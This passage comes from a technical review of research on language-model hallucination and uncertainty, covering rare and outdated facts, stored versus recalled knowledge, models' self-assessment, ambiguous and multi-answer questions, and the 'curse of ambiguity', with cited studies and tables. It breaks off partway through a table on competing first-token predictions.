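The uncertainty scores are perplexity for the open models and stated uncertainty for the GPT models, so they can only be compared within a row. An unfamiliar name can raise perplexity by itself, which may explain some of the increase in the open models. It doesn't explain why GPT-4o's stated uncertainty more than doubled.

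More recent evidence comes from Smith and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, and scored almost 9,000 references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million papers in the OpenAlex database, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. For 16 open models they fitted this formula:

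quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.81 on climate change and 0.35 on rural school dropout. For one with 8 billion, it gives 0.26 and 0.04. Having ten times as many papers on a topic raises the result about as much as doubling the model's size. Size and topic together explain 60 per cent of the variation in quality.

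DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model Smith and colleagues tested, scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout. That comparison is extreme. Across all 24 topics, the model's scores had almost no correlation with the number of papers on each topic (0.02, against a median of 0.55 for all the models). Smith and colleagues attribute this to the model getting nearly everything right. The number of papers is only a rough guide to how often a topic appears in training data, which the researchers couldn't inspect.

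Controlled training experiments give stronger evidence that rarity itself causes the failures. For *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into ordinary web text and trained small models on the mixture. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. The models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose from 20 per cent at roughly 10 appearances to 80 per cent at roughly 100. The researchers assigned names and facts to the frequency groups independently, so the rare facts were no harder than the common ones. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) found that, in models with 360 million parameters, accuracy on invented facts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of appearances and levelled off near 1,000 appearances. These thresholds probably don't carry over to much larger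 models, which memorise more from the same text.

Standard measures of training progress can hide the problem. When Lu and Zhang trained models on the same mixture with less precise arithmetic, the models needed about 1.5 times as many appearances to learn a fact, but their average prediction error rose by only 2 per cent.

A later section covers a statistical argument that rare facts produce errors, but a model can still be confident in those errors. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. Average confidence in wrong answers, across models and subjects, was 0.765. For ChatGPT, about 40 to 70 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the subject, were better known than the right ones. A model that doesn't know who directed a film may name a more famous director, or the film's producer.

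Confidence in those wrong answers was generally higher when the answer was more familiar or appeared more often alongside the subject of the question. For ChatGPT's wrong answers about songs, the correlation between confidence and how often the answer and subject appeared together was 0.66, but for basketball it was only 0.04. Ni and colleagues suggest that players and cities appear together too rarely for differences in frequency to affect confidence. Familiar wrong answers can therefore keep a model confident about some rare facts, even if its confidence falls on average as facts become rarer.

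### Out-of-date facts

Models sometimes give a familiar answer that was once correct but is now out of date. In 2025, Vietnam merged many of its administrative units into others. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested whether models' answers reflected the old or the new units. For units absorbed in the reform, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89 to 100 per cent of the time.

Many of the models had learned about the change but gave the old answer unless the question named the reform. A question that didn't name it would therefore make a recall problem look like outdated knowledge. The remaining four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, gave only the old answer 6 to 70 per cent of the time. Adding a post-reform date to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, cut that to between 0 and 38 per cent.

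*ViAdminShift* suggests that the old map may dominate because much more text describes it. If so, the model's certainty may depend more on how much text supports each answer than on which answer is current.

### Stored but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often models store facts that they can't recall. They prepared ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave them to 13 models. Each model answered every question eight times, and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

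To test storage, they showed the model the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact. It then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text. Two ran in the same direction as the original sentence, such as where Oasis played their first gig. The other two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Their definitions are:

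encoded = the model passes at least one of the two storage tasks

known = the model passes all four recall questions

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not directly recall 26 to 34 per cent. When they generated intermediate text before answering, called "thinking", these recall failures fell to 11 or 12 per cent. Encoding was still a serious problem for small models. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23 per cent at 27 billion.

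The results suggest that rarity makes facts harder to recall in large models, rather than preventing storage as it seems to do in small ones. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. Lu and Zhang, by contrast, tested recall in small models by giving them the opening of a sentence from the training text, which is close to testing storage. Those models probably hadn't stored the rare facts at all.

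However, part of the difference between storage and recall comes from the definitions. Suppose a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing any question, independently of the others, and the Wikipedia text made no difference. It would pass at least one of the two storage tasks 99 per cent of the time (1 − 0.1²) and all four recall questions only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). Those numbers are close to the ones reported for the strongest models. In reality, a model that fails one question about a fact is more likely to fail the others, which would shrink this effect but probably not eliminate it.

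The result for reversed questions avoids this objection, because it compares two questions with two others. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts in the original direction and 74 per cent in reverse. When the models only had to pick the answer from a list, reversed questions were no harder, so the models had evidently learned the connection but had trouble producing the answer. With thinking, the thinking-optimised models recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the encoded facts they had failed to recall without it, but at most 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. These results are good evidence that recall is the main bottleneck for the strongest models, although the size of the problem depends on how many questions a model has to answer correctly.

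Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests. Although this seems to contradict the Jack Back example, they reworded whole questions, whereas Nishida and colleagues replaced the name of the subject. Calderon and colleagues also compared overall score distributions, in which changes in opposite directions can cancel out. The facts they tested come from Wikipedia too, so the 95 to 98 per cent figure is only weak evidence about facts in more obscure sources.

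Thinking helps a model recall a fact even when the question requires no reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that models often generate related facts first, which makes the answer easier to retrieve. If the model invents one of those related facts, the final answer is more likely to be wrong.

### Right answers that a model never gives

A model may also favour the right answer internally and almost never produce it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it hadn't come up. They then scored all the answers and calculated:

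K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of the answer or of "True" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear classifier that the researchers trained on the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external score. All three models met this criterion. The internal score's relative advantage averaged 40 per cent, but it was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama.

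In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The right answer had the higher probability in only three of them, so K was 0.375. The classifier ranked all eight pairs correctly. Repeated sampling would mostly produce "BMW" and almost never the right answer.

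In about 7 per cent of questions, no right answer appeared in 1,000 samples, yet when one was added, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer. Some of these cases could be luck. A random ranking of one right answer and four wrong ones, as in the Volvo example, would put the right one first one time in five. Luck is less likely to explain the higher average K across all three models and all four kinds of question.

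Even so, it is easier for a model to recognise an answer that a researcher supplies than to produce it. Average accuracy was 21.2 per cent with greedy decoding, and rose to 23.7 per cent when the answer that the classifier scored highest was chosen from the 1,000 samples. It would have been 32 per cent if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

### Can a model tell that it lacks a fact?

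Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, were among the first to train language models to predict whether they could answer a question. They sampled 30 answers to each question, recorded the fraction that were right, and trained the model to estimate that fraction from the question alone. They called the estimate P(IK), for "I know".

The table gives P(IK)'s AUROC for separating questions that the paper's largest model, with 52 billion parameters, can usually answer from those it usually can't.

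| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia worked well for trivia and arithmetic but only modestly elsewhere. Even when the model still ranked new kinds of question well, its estimates were often poorly calibrated. P(IK) did rise when the prompt included relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, adding a Wikipedia article with the answer raised it from 18 to 78 per cent.

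P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for models in general. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. So P(IK) partly reflects which questions the particular model can answer, but the differences of 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points are small.

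In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic before answering. They defined accuracy as the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73, but the trained estimates came from a classifier attached to the network, not from the model's own words.

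They then compared the predictions with output consistency, a measure of how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

H is the entropy over the options and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, but its consistency is 0.88 either way.

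The models' predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy on questions close to the training data, and with consistency on more distant ones. When the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic and tested it on new arithmetic questions, its predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When they trained it on medical questions and tested it on different medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On many of the medical questions, the model reliably chose the same wrong option but still predicted high accuracy. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also correlated more strongly with consistency when the test questions were about science or medicine.

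On unfamiliar subjects, these models could mostly detect when their probabilities were spread out, but not when they were concentrated on a wrong answer. Yax and colleagues argue that this failure may be hard to avoid, because a false belief learned from the training text can produce the same internal signal as a true one. Their models were small and answered without reasoning first, so larger ones might do better. Researchers have also found a circuit that distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, which a later section describes.

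A model's activations may help identify which of its facts are out of date. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used dated Wikidata records to label 3,511 questions by whether the answer had changed after each model's training data ended. A linear classifier on the models' activations could predict which answers had changed, using a signal separate from both correctness and uncertainty. The models couldn't have learned about these later changes, so the classifier may be detecting the kinds of fact that tend to change, such as who leads a government. That would still help a system decide which confident answers to look up.

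## Ambiguous questions and questions with several right answers

A model could store every fact and still be uncertain how to answer "Who won the cup?", because the question doesn't specify the cup or the year. "Name a desert animal" is a clear request, but it also leaves several answers open, because "camel", "fennec fox" and "scorpion" all satisfy it.

If the user explains that the cup is the 2022 men's football World Cup, "Argentina" is the only right answer. Clarification can't narrow "Name a desert animal" in the same way, because its meaning is already clear. A user who added details until only the fennec fox fitted would be asking a different question.

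Both kinds of question can make a model's repeated answers vary, so methods that look for varied answers tend to confuse the two. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, propose looking for logical conflict between the answers instead. On their definition, a question is ambiguous if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi is the capital of the country and Atlanta of the US state. "Where is the Colosseum?" might get the answers "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe", but all three are true, so a chatbot doesn't need to ask which one the user wants.

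Ambiguity can arise in at least five ways:

- A word has several senses. "How much does a mouse weigh?" has one answer for the animal and another for the computer accessory.
- The grammar allows two structures. "Did Ana see the man with the telescope?" may be about a man who had a telescope, or about whether Ana used one.
- A name could refer to several things, as in "When was George Bush president?"
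- The answer depends on the date, as in "Who is the prime minister?"
- The question omits a detail. The boiling point of water, for example, depends on the air pressure.

### How common ambiguity is

For *AmbigQA* (2020), Min, Michael and colleagues asked annotators to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. The annotators also rewrote each ambiguous question once per answer, so that each version had only one answer. In the two parts of the dataset that several people checked, 51 and 56 per cent of questions had more than one answer.

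Min and colleagues also sorted a random sample of 100 questions by the source of their ambiguity. The shares for the different sources add up to more than 100 per cent because some questions were ambiguous in more than one way.

| What is unclear | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which event | 39% | The season in which two characters marry in *Grey's Anatomy* (informally in season 5, legally in season 7) |
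| Which property | 27% | The number of episodes in a series (25, or 26 with a special episode) |
| Which person or thing | 23% | The career sacks of the American footballer Clay Matthews (69.5 for Clay Matthews Jr., 91.5 for Clay Matthews III) |
| What kind of answer | 16% | Who sings a certain song (the band, or its lead singer) |
| Which time | 13% | When the new season of *Family Guy* comes out |
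| Which of two questions | 3% | Who was "British PM and viceroy" during a political movement in India |

Whether half of all questions are ambiguous depends on how finely you distinguish their possible meanings. The annotators dated the first Harry Potter film's release to both 4 November 2001, when it premiered in London, and 16 November, when it opened in cinemas. Most people who ask when it came out probably want the second date. Annotators working separately often found different answers, with an overlap of only 60.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues found 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier work had treated as ambiguous but whose answers don't conflict. The answers to one, about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, name the same place by peak, state and country.

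Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to classify 3,824 questions from four standard tests of factual knowledge. The model marked 16 per cent of the questions in TriviaQA as underspecified and 53 per cent of those in FRAMES, a set of harder questions that combine several facts. These shares are approximate, since the model matched expert labels only 77 per cent of the time.

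Huang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the unclear questions to fit the reference answers. GPT-4o's score on the unclear Google questions, based on how many words its answers shared with the reference, rose from 37.0 to 57.3 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on three of the four question sets but fell from 76.0 to 74.4 per cent on TriviaQA. Because the rewriting model saw the reference answers, the rewritten questions may have hinted at them, so they treat the gains as an upper limit.

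Some apparent hallucinations are probably reasonable answers to another reading of the question. When asked "Who is the richest club in the championship?", GPT-4o answered "Leicester City", but the reference answer was "Manchester City". "The championship" could mean England's second-tier football league, in which Leicester has played, or the country's top competition. Researchers who count every mismatch with the reference answer as a hallucination would include this answer.

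### Two readings of an unfinished sentence

A model processes text from left to right, so even a clear sentence can be ambiguous partway through. "The employees understood the contract" could end there or continue with "would be changed". Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, used such fragments to test whether models give weight to both readings. For each fragment, they generated 100 completions with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 100 with an older kind of network. They then used a grammar parser to identify which reading each completion implied.

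For fragments like the one about the contract, 27 per cent of GPT-2's completions took the second reading on average. Adding "that" after "understood", which rules out the first reading, raised the share to nearly 100 per cent. Completions of other fragments favoured one reading much more strongly. After "Even though the band left the party", only 3 per cent made the party the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on for another hour". A grammatical ambiguity therefore doesn't always produce much uncertainty, because one reading may be far more common in the training text.

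GPT-2 also had trouble when a later word ruled out the reading it had treated as more likely. About a quarter of its completions of fragments like "As the couple danced the tango began" mixed the grammar of both readings, as in "the tango began, the paparazzi swooned".

Varied completions show that both readings affect the output, but they don't show how the network represents them. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to study two small models. Sparse autoencoders break a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. Most of the active features supported one reading, but some supported the other at the same time. Strengthening or weakening selected features changed which reading the model favoured. The features they examined in the smaller model did not reproduce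 its full behaviour, so they explain only part of how it handles these sentences.

Models may consider more readings of a sentence at once than people do. Readers slow down when a sentence turns out to have an unexpected structure, and they slow down more than language models' probabilities would predict. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) tested whether this is because models consider too many grammatical structures at once. Restricting models to structures that fitted the initial reading made the predicted slowdown larger than when they had to consider both readings, though still smaller than in people. However, the effect was smallest when the models could keep only one structure at a time, which is evidence against the explanation.

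A rejected reading can also influence the text that follows. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) tested 24 models with up to 70 billion parameters on sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". The deer first seems to be what the man hunted, but "ran" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. After reading such a sentence, the models were more likely to treat a noun in the next sentence as the object of its verb. On average, the odds of that structure roughly doubled, an effect about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the noun really was an object.

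Ding traced most of this effect in the two largest models to the internal states for "the deer", which the models computed before reading "ran". A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, doesn't revise those states when it reads later words. Similarly, in 8 of 9 models, a factual value still influenced predictions after a later sentence had corrected it. Clarifying a question may therefore not remove all of the original uncertainty, although Ding tested planted sentences and corrections, not users' clarifications.

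### Signals of ambiguity inside a model

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, used linear classifiers to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones based on a model's activations. The classifiers were 91 to 97 per cent accurate across three open models and two datasets. A few neurons, in some cases just one, carried most of the signal. Changing the activity of those neurons made the models more likely to decline or ask for clarification instead of answering directly.

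That accuracy is probably too high to reflect ambiguity alone. The classifiers learned from pairs in which the clear question had context that the ambiguous one lacked, and Min and colleagues had found that annotators often clarified questions by adding a year. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting dates and other added details. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) raise a similar concern about comparing original questions with rewritten ones in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*. Their classifiers, which had to work without such cues, reached an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.73 on AmbigQA using Llama 3.1 8B's activations.

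Semantic entropy did much worse on the same task, with an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing. Neither high nor low entropy is therefore good evidence of whether a question is ambiguous. Entropy can be low even when a question is ambiguous, because models often answer one reading without mentioning the others.

Ambiguity also makes uncertainty less useful for predicting errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that error rates rose with semantic entropy when questions were clear but changed little when they were ambiguous. Telling their error predictor whether each question was ambiguous improved its predictions, even on TriviaQA, where most questions are clear. They also summarise a proof by Tomov and others, which shows that measures based on agreement between answers are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only when there is no ambiguity or other randomness in the correct answer.

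### Separating the readings with clarifications

If total entropy can't reveal ambiguity, changing the question might. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, proposed a method that needs no access to a model's weights. It has four steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "The cup is the 2022 men's football World Cup".
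2. The model under test answers the question with each clarification attached. Hou and colleagues used ten sampled answers to estimate each distribution, after grouping answers with the same meaning.
3. They average the distributions for all the clarified versions and calculate the entropy of the result.
4. They calculate the entropy of each version separately, average these figures, and subtract that average from the total.

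The remainder is how much the clarified versions disagree. If C is the clarification and Y is the answer to the question x, the formula is:

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, C)]

The term on the left is the total entropy, I(Y; C | x) is the disagreement between the clarified versions of the question, and E[H(Y | x, C)] is the average entropy within each version. The same formula separates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty when different versions of the model are used instead of different clarifications. Disagreement between clarifications suggests an ambiguous question rather than the missing knowledge suggested by disagreement between models.

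Suppose "Who won the cup?" has two equally likely readings, the 2022 men's World Cup and the 2023 women's World Cup. The model has learned both winners, so it gives "Argentina" a probability of 1 under the first reading and "Spain" a probability of 1 under the second. Now suppose someone asks it to name one of the two main sides in the English Civil War. That question has only one reading, and the model gives "Royalists" and "Parliamentarians" a probability of 0.5 each.

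| Question | Averaged prediction | Total entropy | Average entropy within versions | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the cup? | Argentina 0.5, Spain 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Name one side in the English Civil War | Royalists 0.5, Parliamentarians 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Both totals are 1 bit, but the first comes entirely from disagreement between readings and the second entirely from uncertainty within a single reading. Both kinds of uncertainty can also occur together. If the model gave Argentina a probability of 1 as the men's winner, and Spain and England 0.5 each as the women's winner, its averaged prediction would be Argentina 0.5, Spain 0.25 and England 0.25. The total would be 1.5 bits, with 1 bit from disagreement and 0.5 bits from average uncertainty within the readings.

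The method doesn't distinguish questions with several right answers from gaps in the model's knowledge. If a model's answers were split between 1912 and 1913 for the date of an event, the question would get the same row in the table as the Civil War question, although only one of the dates could be right. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the second term represents missing knowledge only if ambiguity is the sole source of randomness in the correct answer, and they concentrate on the first term.

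They tested whether disagreement could identify ambiguous questions and ambiguous instructions. They took 200 questions from AmbigQA and created their own set of instructions, called AmbigInst. The figures are AUROCs for GPT-3.5's answers.

| Measure | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Disagreement, with generated clarifications | 0.717 | 0.813 |
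| Disagreement, with the datasets' own clarifications | 0.898 | 0.967 |

Disagreement identified ambiguous questions much better than total entropy did. The last row suggests that the main difficulty is finding the right clarifications, which is harder on AmbigQA because many of its readings become apparent only after some research. Missing knowledge can therefore make an ambiguous question look clear. For example, a clarifying model without the information that the Harry Potter film had a separate premiere is unlikely to produce that reading.

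The opposite error also occurs. Clear questions should produce no disagreement, but those in AmbigQA had an average score of 0.28, compared with 0.67 for the ambiguous ones. Some of the generated clarifications may have changed the question, and ten answers per distribution would produce some disagreement by chance. When Hou and colleagues clarified the questions a second time, disagreement fell sharply, as it should if the first round had removed most of the ambiguity.

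They also tried the standard formula, varying the worked examples in the prompt to imitate an ensemble of different models. The part of the entropy that should have reflected ambiguity averaged 0.13 for both clear and ambiguous questions. Changing the examples evidently did not produce the variety of models that the formula requires.

### When several answers are right

Clarification cannot reduce the entropy of a clear question with several right answers, and a model that knows more of those answers may be more uncertain by this measure. Suppose a question has N right answers and a model gives each a probability of 1/N. Each of the N terms in the entropy is then (1/N) log₂ N, so:

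H = −Σ (1/N) log₂ (1/N) = N × (1/N) × log₂ N = log₂ N

If a model chooses evenly among the right answers to a question, the entropy is 1 bit for two answers, 3 bits for eight and about 6.6 bits for 100. A model that chooses evenly among eight desert animals when asked to name one has the same entropy as a model that chooses evenly among eight possible birthdays for one person. The first model can't give a wrong answer, but the second will be wrong at least seven times out of eight on average.

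Real models rarely divide their probability so evenly. A model that gave "camel" a probability of 0.7 and three other desert animals 0.1 each would have an entropy of 1.36 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four were equally likely. When a question has N right answers, log₂ N is the highest entropy a model can have without giving any probability to a wrong answer.

The MAQA dataset by Yang and colleagues contains 2,042 questions with several right answers: 642 about world knowledge, 400 about mathematics and 1,000 about common sense. Fifty of the world-knowledge questions, including one about the members of the Commonwealth, have more than ten answers. Each question requires a list of all the right answers.

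On the world-knowledge questions, the probability of a model's top answer fell as the number of right answers rose. But the combined probability of its five most likely tokens stayed about the same, which suggests that the probability was spreading among a few candidates rather than across the whole vocabulary.

The table shows how well three measures separated right answers from wrong ones, both on questions with more than one right answer and on similar datasets in which each question had only one. The figures are average AUROCs. The entropy figures come from six open models and the others come from five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

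| Measure | World knowledge: one answer | World knowledge: several | Mathematics: one answer | Mathematics: several | Common sense: one answer | Common sense: several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of an answer's first token | 0.749 | 0.682 | 0.631 | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.541 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.652 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.636 | 0.583 | 0.528 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.645 | 0.658 |

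Entropy became less useful, while agreement between samples held up well on average, though results varied widely between models. On world knowledge, the score for agreement fell from 0.816 to 0.621 for Qwen1.5 7B and rose from 0.758 to 0.850 for Mistral 7B. Some of the differences may be unrelated to the number of right answers, because the one-answer and several-answer datasets also contained different questions, and the common-sense task changed from answering one true-or-false question to picking out the true statements in a list.

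Agreement may have done well partly because MAQA asks for complete lists. A model that knows every member of a band can give the same list each time, but if the prompt asks for just one member, it may name a different one in each sample and look uncertain despite knowing them all. *Why Don't You Know?* asked for one answer to questions with several acceptable answers, and to versions of the same questions with only one. It measured the usefulness of each method's scores on a scale where random scores get 0 and perfect ones get 1. The result for agreement fell from 0.511 with one acceptable answer to 0.386 with several, and the result for stated confidence fell further, from 0.611 to 0.262.

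On the mathematics and common-sense tasks, the problem was that models became more certain after giving the first answer in a list, and some assigned later answers average probabilities above 0.9. Yang and colleagues found that prompting a model to reason step by step raised these probabilities, so the low entropy of a later answer may reflect the text the model has already written more than whether the answer is right.

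They also compared MAQA with AmbigQA, using Llama 3 8B. The AUROC of entropy fell from 0.810 to 0.701 on MAQA's world-knowledge questions, but only from 0.786 to 0.762 on AmbigQA's ambiguous questions. They explain that a model usually picks one reading of an ambiguous question and gives one answer, whereas it has to consider several answers to a MAQA question. This fits the low scores for detecting ambiguity from entropy, but is harder to reconcile with Staliūnaitė and colleagues' finding that ambiguity makes semantic entropy much worse at predicting errors. The results may disagree because the two groups used different measures and only Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a model to predict errors from them.

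### Conflicting training data

A model may also spread probability across several answers to a clear question with one right answer if its training documents give different answers. Suppose three quarters of the documents about a battle date it to 1 October and the rest to 2 October. A well-calibrated model would give the dates probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, an entropy of 0.81 bits. Adding more documents with the same mixture of dates would not change these probabilities.

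Conflicting sources differ from the rare facts in the previous section, which a model could learn from more text of the same kind. A model trained on conflicting sources may have learned both claims thoroughly and still need some way to tell which sources are reliable. Conflicting training data is therefore one of the more plausible reasons for predictions to compete when the question is clear and the fact isn't rare. In practice it is still a knowledge gap, since a reliable source would settle the matter.

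Many documents that seem to conflict are describing different things. One page may give the date of a film's premiere and another the date it reached cinemas. Two documents may use different names for the same Vietnamese province because one was written before the name changed and the other after. In such cases, a more specific question would have one right answer.

There is little direct evidence about how conflicting data affects models. Staliūnaitė and colleagues used NCQA, a set of 434 yes-or-no questions from fact-checking sources. Some of the questions have strong evidence on both sides, such as "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" On a validation set of 100 questions, none of their individual measures for Llama 3.1 8B identified the conflicting ones with an AUROC above 0.60. The set is small, and even when evidence in the world conflicts, the two sides may not appear equally often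 in a model's training text.

Questions like this also fit awkwardly with the definition in Lee and colleagues. "Yes" and "no" can't both be true under one reading, so if both count as valid answers, the question is ambiguous. It might help if the user said what they mean by "dark", but historians who agreed on the meaning could still disagree about the evidence.

### The curse of ambiguity

The spread in a model's probabilities can accurately reflect an unclear question, several right answers or a mixed body of text. But models learn spread-out distributions less accurately than concentrated ones, according to Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*. They use "ambiguity" for any spread in the next-token probabilities, whatever its cause, so the term covers both "Name a desert animal" and "Who won the cup?"

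Their theory concerns a simplified version of a model's last layer, which turns a list of h numbers representing the context (the text so far) into scores for a vocabulary of d tokens. Each context has k equally likely next tokens, so k = 1 means only one continuation is possible. The researchers measure error by the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which is zero when the two match. They find four difficulties that grow with k.

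The first is storage. The layer stores all its contexts in the same weights, so each one interferes with the others. With n contexts, the interference has a variance of about nk/hd, while the signal for the right tokens has a fixed strength. Recall becomes unreliable once the interference is as strong as the signal, which gives a limit of roughly:

number of contexts stored ∝ hd / k

A context with ten possible continuations therefore takes up about as much capacity as ten contexts with one continuation each.

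Spread-out distributions also need longer representations. Even an ideal network needs at least 2k numbers per context (h ≥ 2k) to represent every possible set of k tokens exactly. Large models use thousands of numbers per context, so this limit probably matters only for very open prompts, not for a question with a handful of answers.

Training is slower as well. If t is the training time, the error D is approximately:

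D ≈ log(d/k) − t/k, early in training

D ≈ k(d − k)/(td), late in training

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the late error for ten possible continuations is about ten times the error for one.

The last difficulty is noise, because training text shows one continuation at a time and never the full distribution. Training on "camel" raises the probability the model gives to "camel" and lowers the probabilities of the other desert animals. In the simplified model, this adds a lasting error of (k − 1)/4k, where k is the number of continuations. It is zero for one continuation, 0.125 for two and 0.225 for ten, and approaches 0.25 as k grows. Conflicting documents would have the same effect, since each one gives the model a single version of the fact.

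Zucchet and colleagues first tested the theory on a small transformer with 4 million parameters. They trained it on text in which each word depended only on the previous two, so they knew the true distribution for every context. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the model's error grew with the effective number of continuations, which is 2 raised to the entropy in bits. The model consistently gave too much probability to words that could not come next, which made the entropy of its predictions too high.

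Changing the training conditions mostly had the predicted effects. Longer representations helped with spread-out distributions but made little difference when only one continuation was possible. Training on the full distribution instead of single samples had the same effects. More parameters and longer training helped about equally in both cases. The researchers saw no sign of the slow early phase, perhaps because even their shortest training run had already passed it.

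The test on natural text is less conclusive, because nobody knows the true next-token distribution. Zucchet and colleagues used the predictions of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, as a substitute and measured how far the 1-billion-parameter version's predictions differed from them. They estimated how common each context was by counting similar ones. The smaller model again did worse on more spread-out distributions, but with many exceptions among rare contexts, where both models could copy an answer from earlier in the text. The larger model also makes errors, so a gap between the two isn't necessarily an error by the smaller one.

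The theory also treats contexts as unrelated, whereas real models can apply what they learn from one context to another. A model that has read many lists of desert animals doesn't have to learn a new distribution for every way of asking for a desert animal. The problem should also be smaller in larger models, because they have more capacity and longer representations.

The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were well calibrated, but this doesn't rule out the curse, because calibration averages over many questions and can hide errors on individual ones. If models also give probability to impossible continuations on factual questions, a model's entropy on a question with N right answers could exceed log₂ N, because some of its probability would be on wrong answers. Zucchet and colleagues measured next-token distributions, not the accuracy of answers, so they did not test whether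 spread-out distributions lead to more false statements.

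## Competing answers at the moment of choosing a word

A language model has to choose one token at a time, even when its probabilities favour several different answers. Two predictions compete when both have substantial weight at the moment of that choice. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, give the example of a question whose right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, a church with several accepted names. A model gave these probabilities to the first token of its answer:

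| First token | Probability | Start of |
|---|---|---|
| Mos | 0.312 | A wrong answer |
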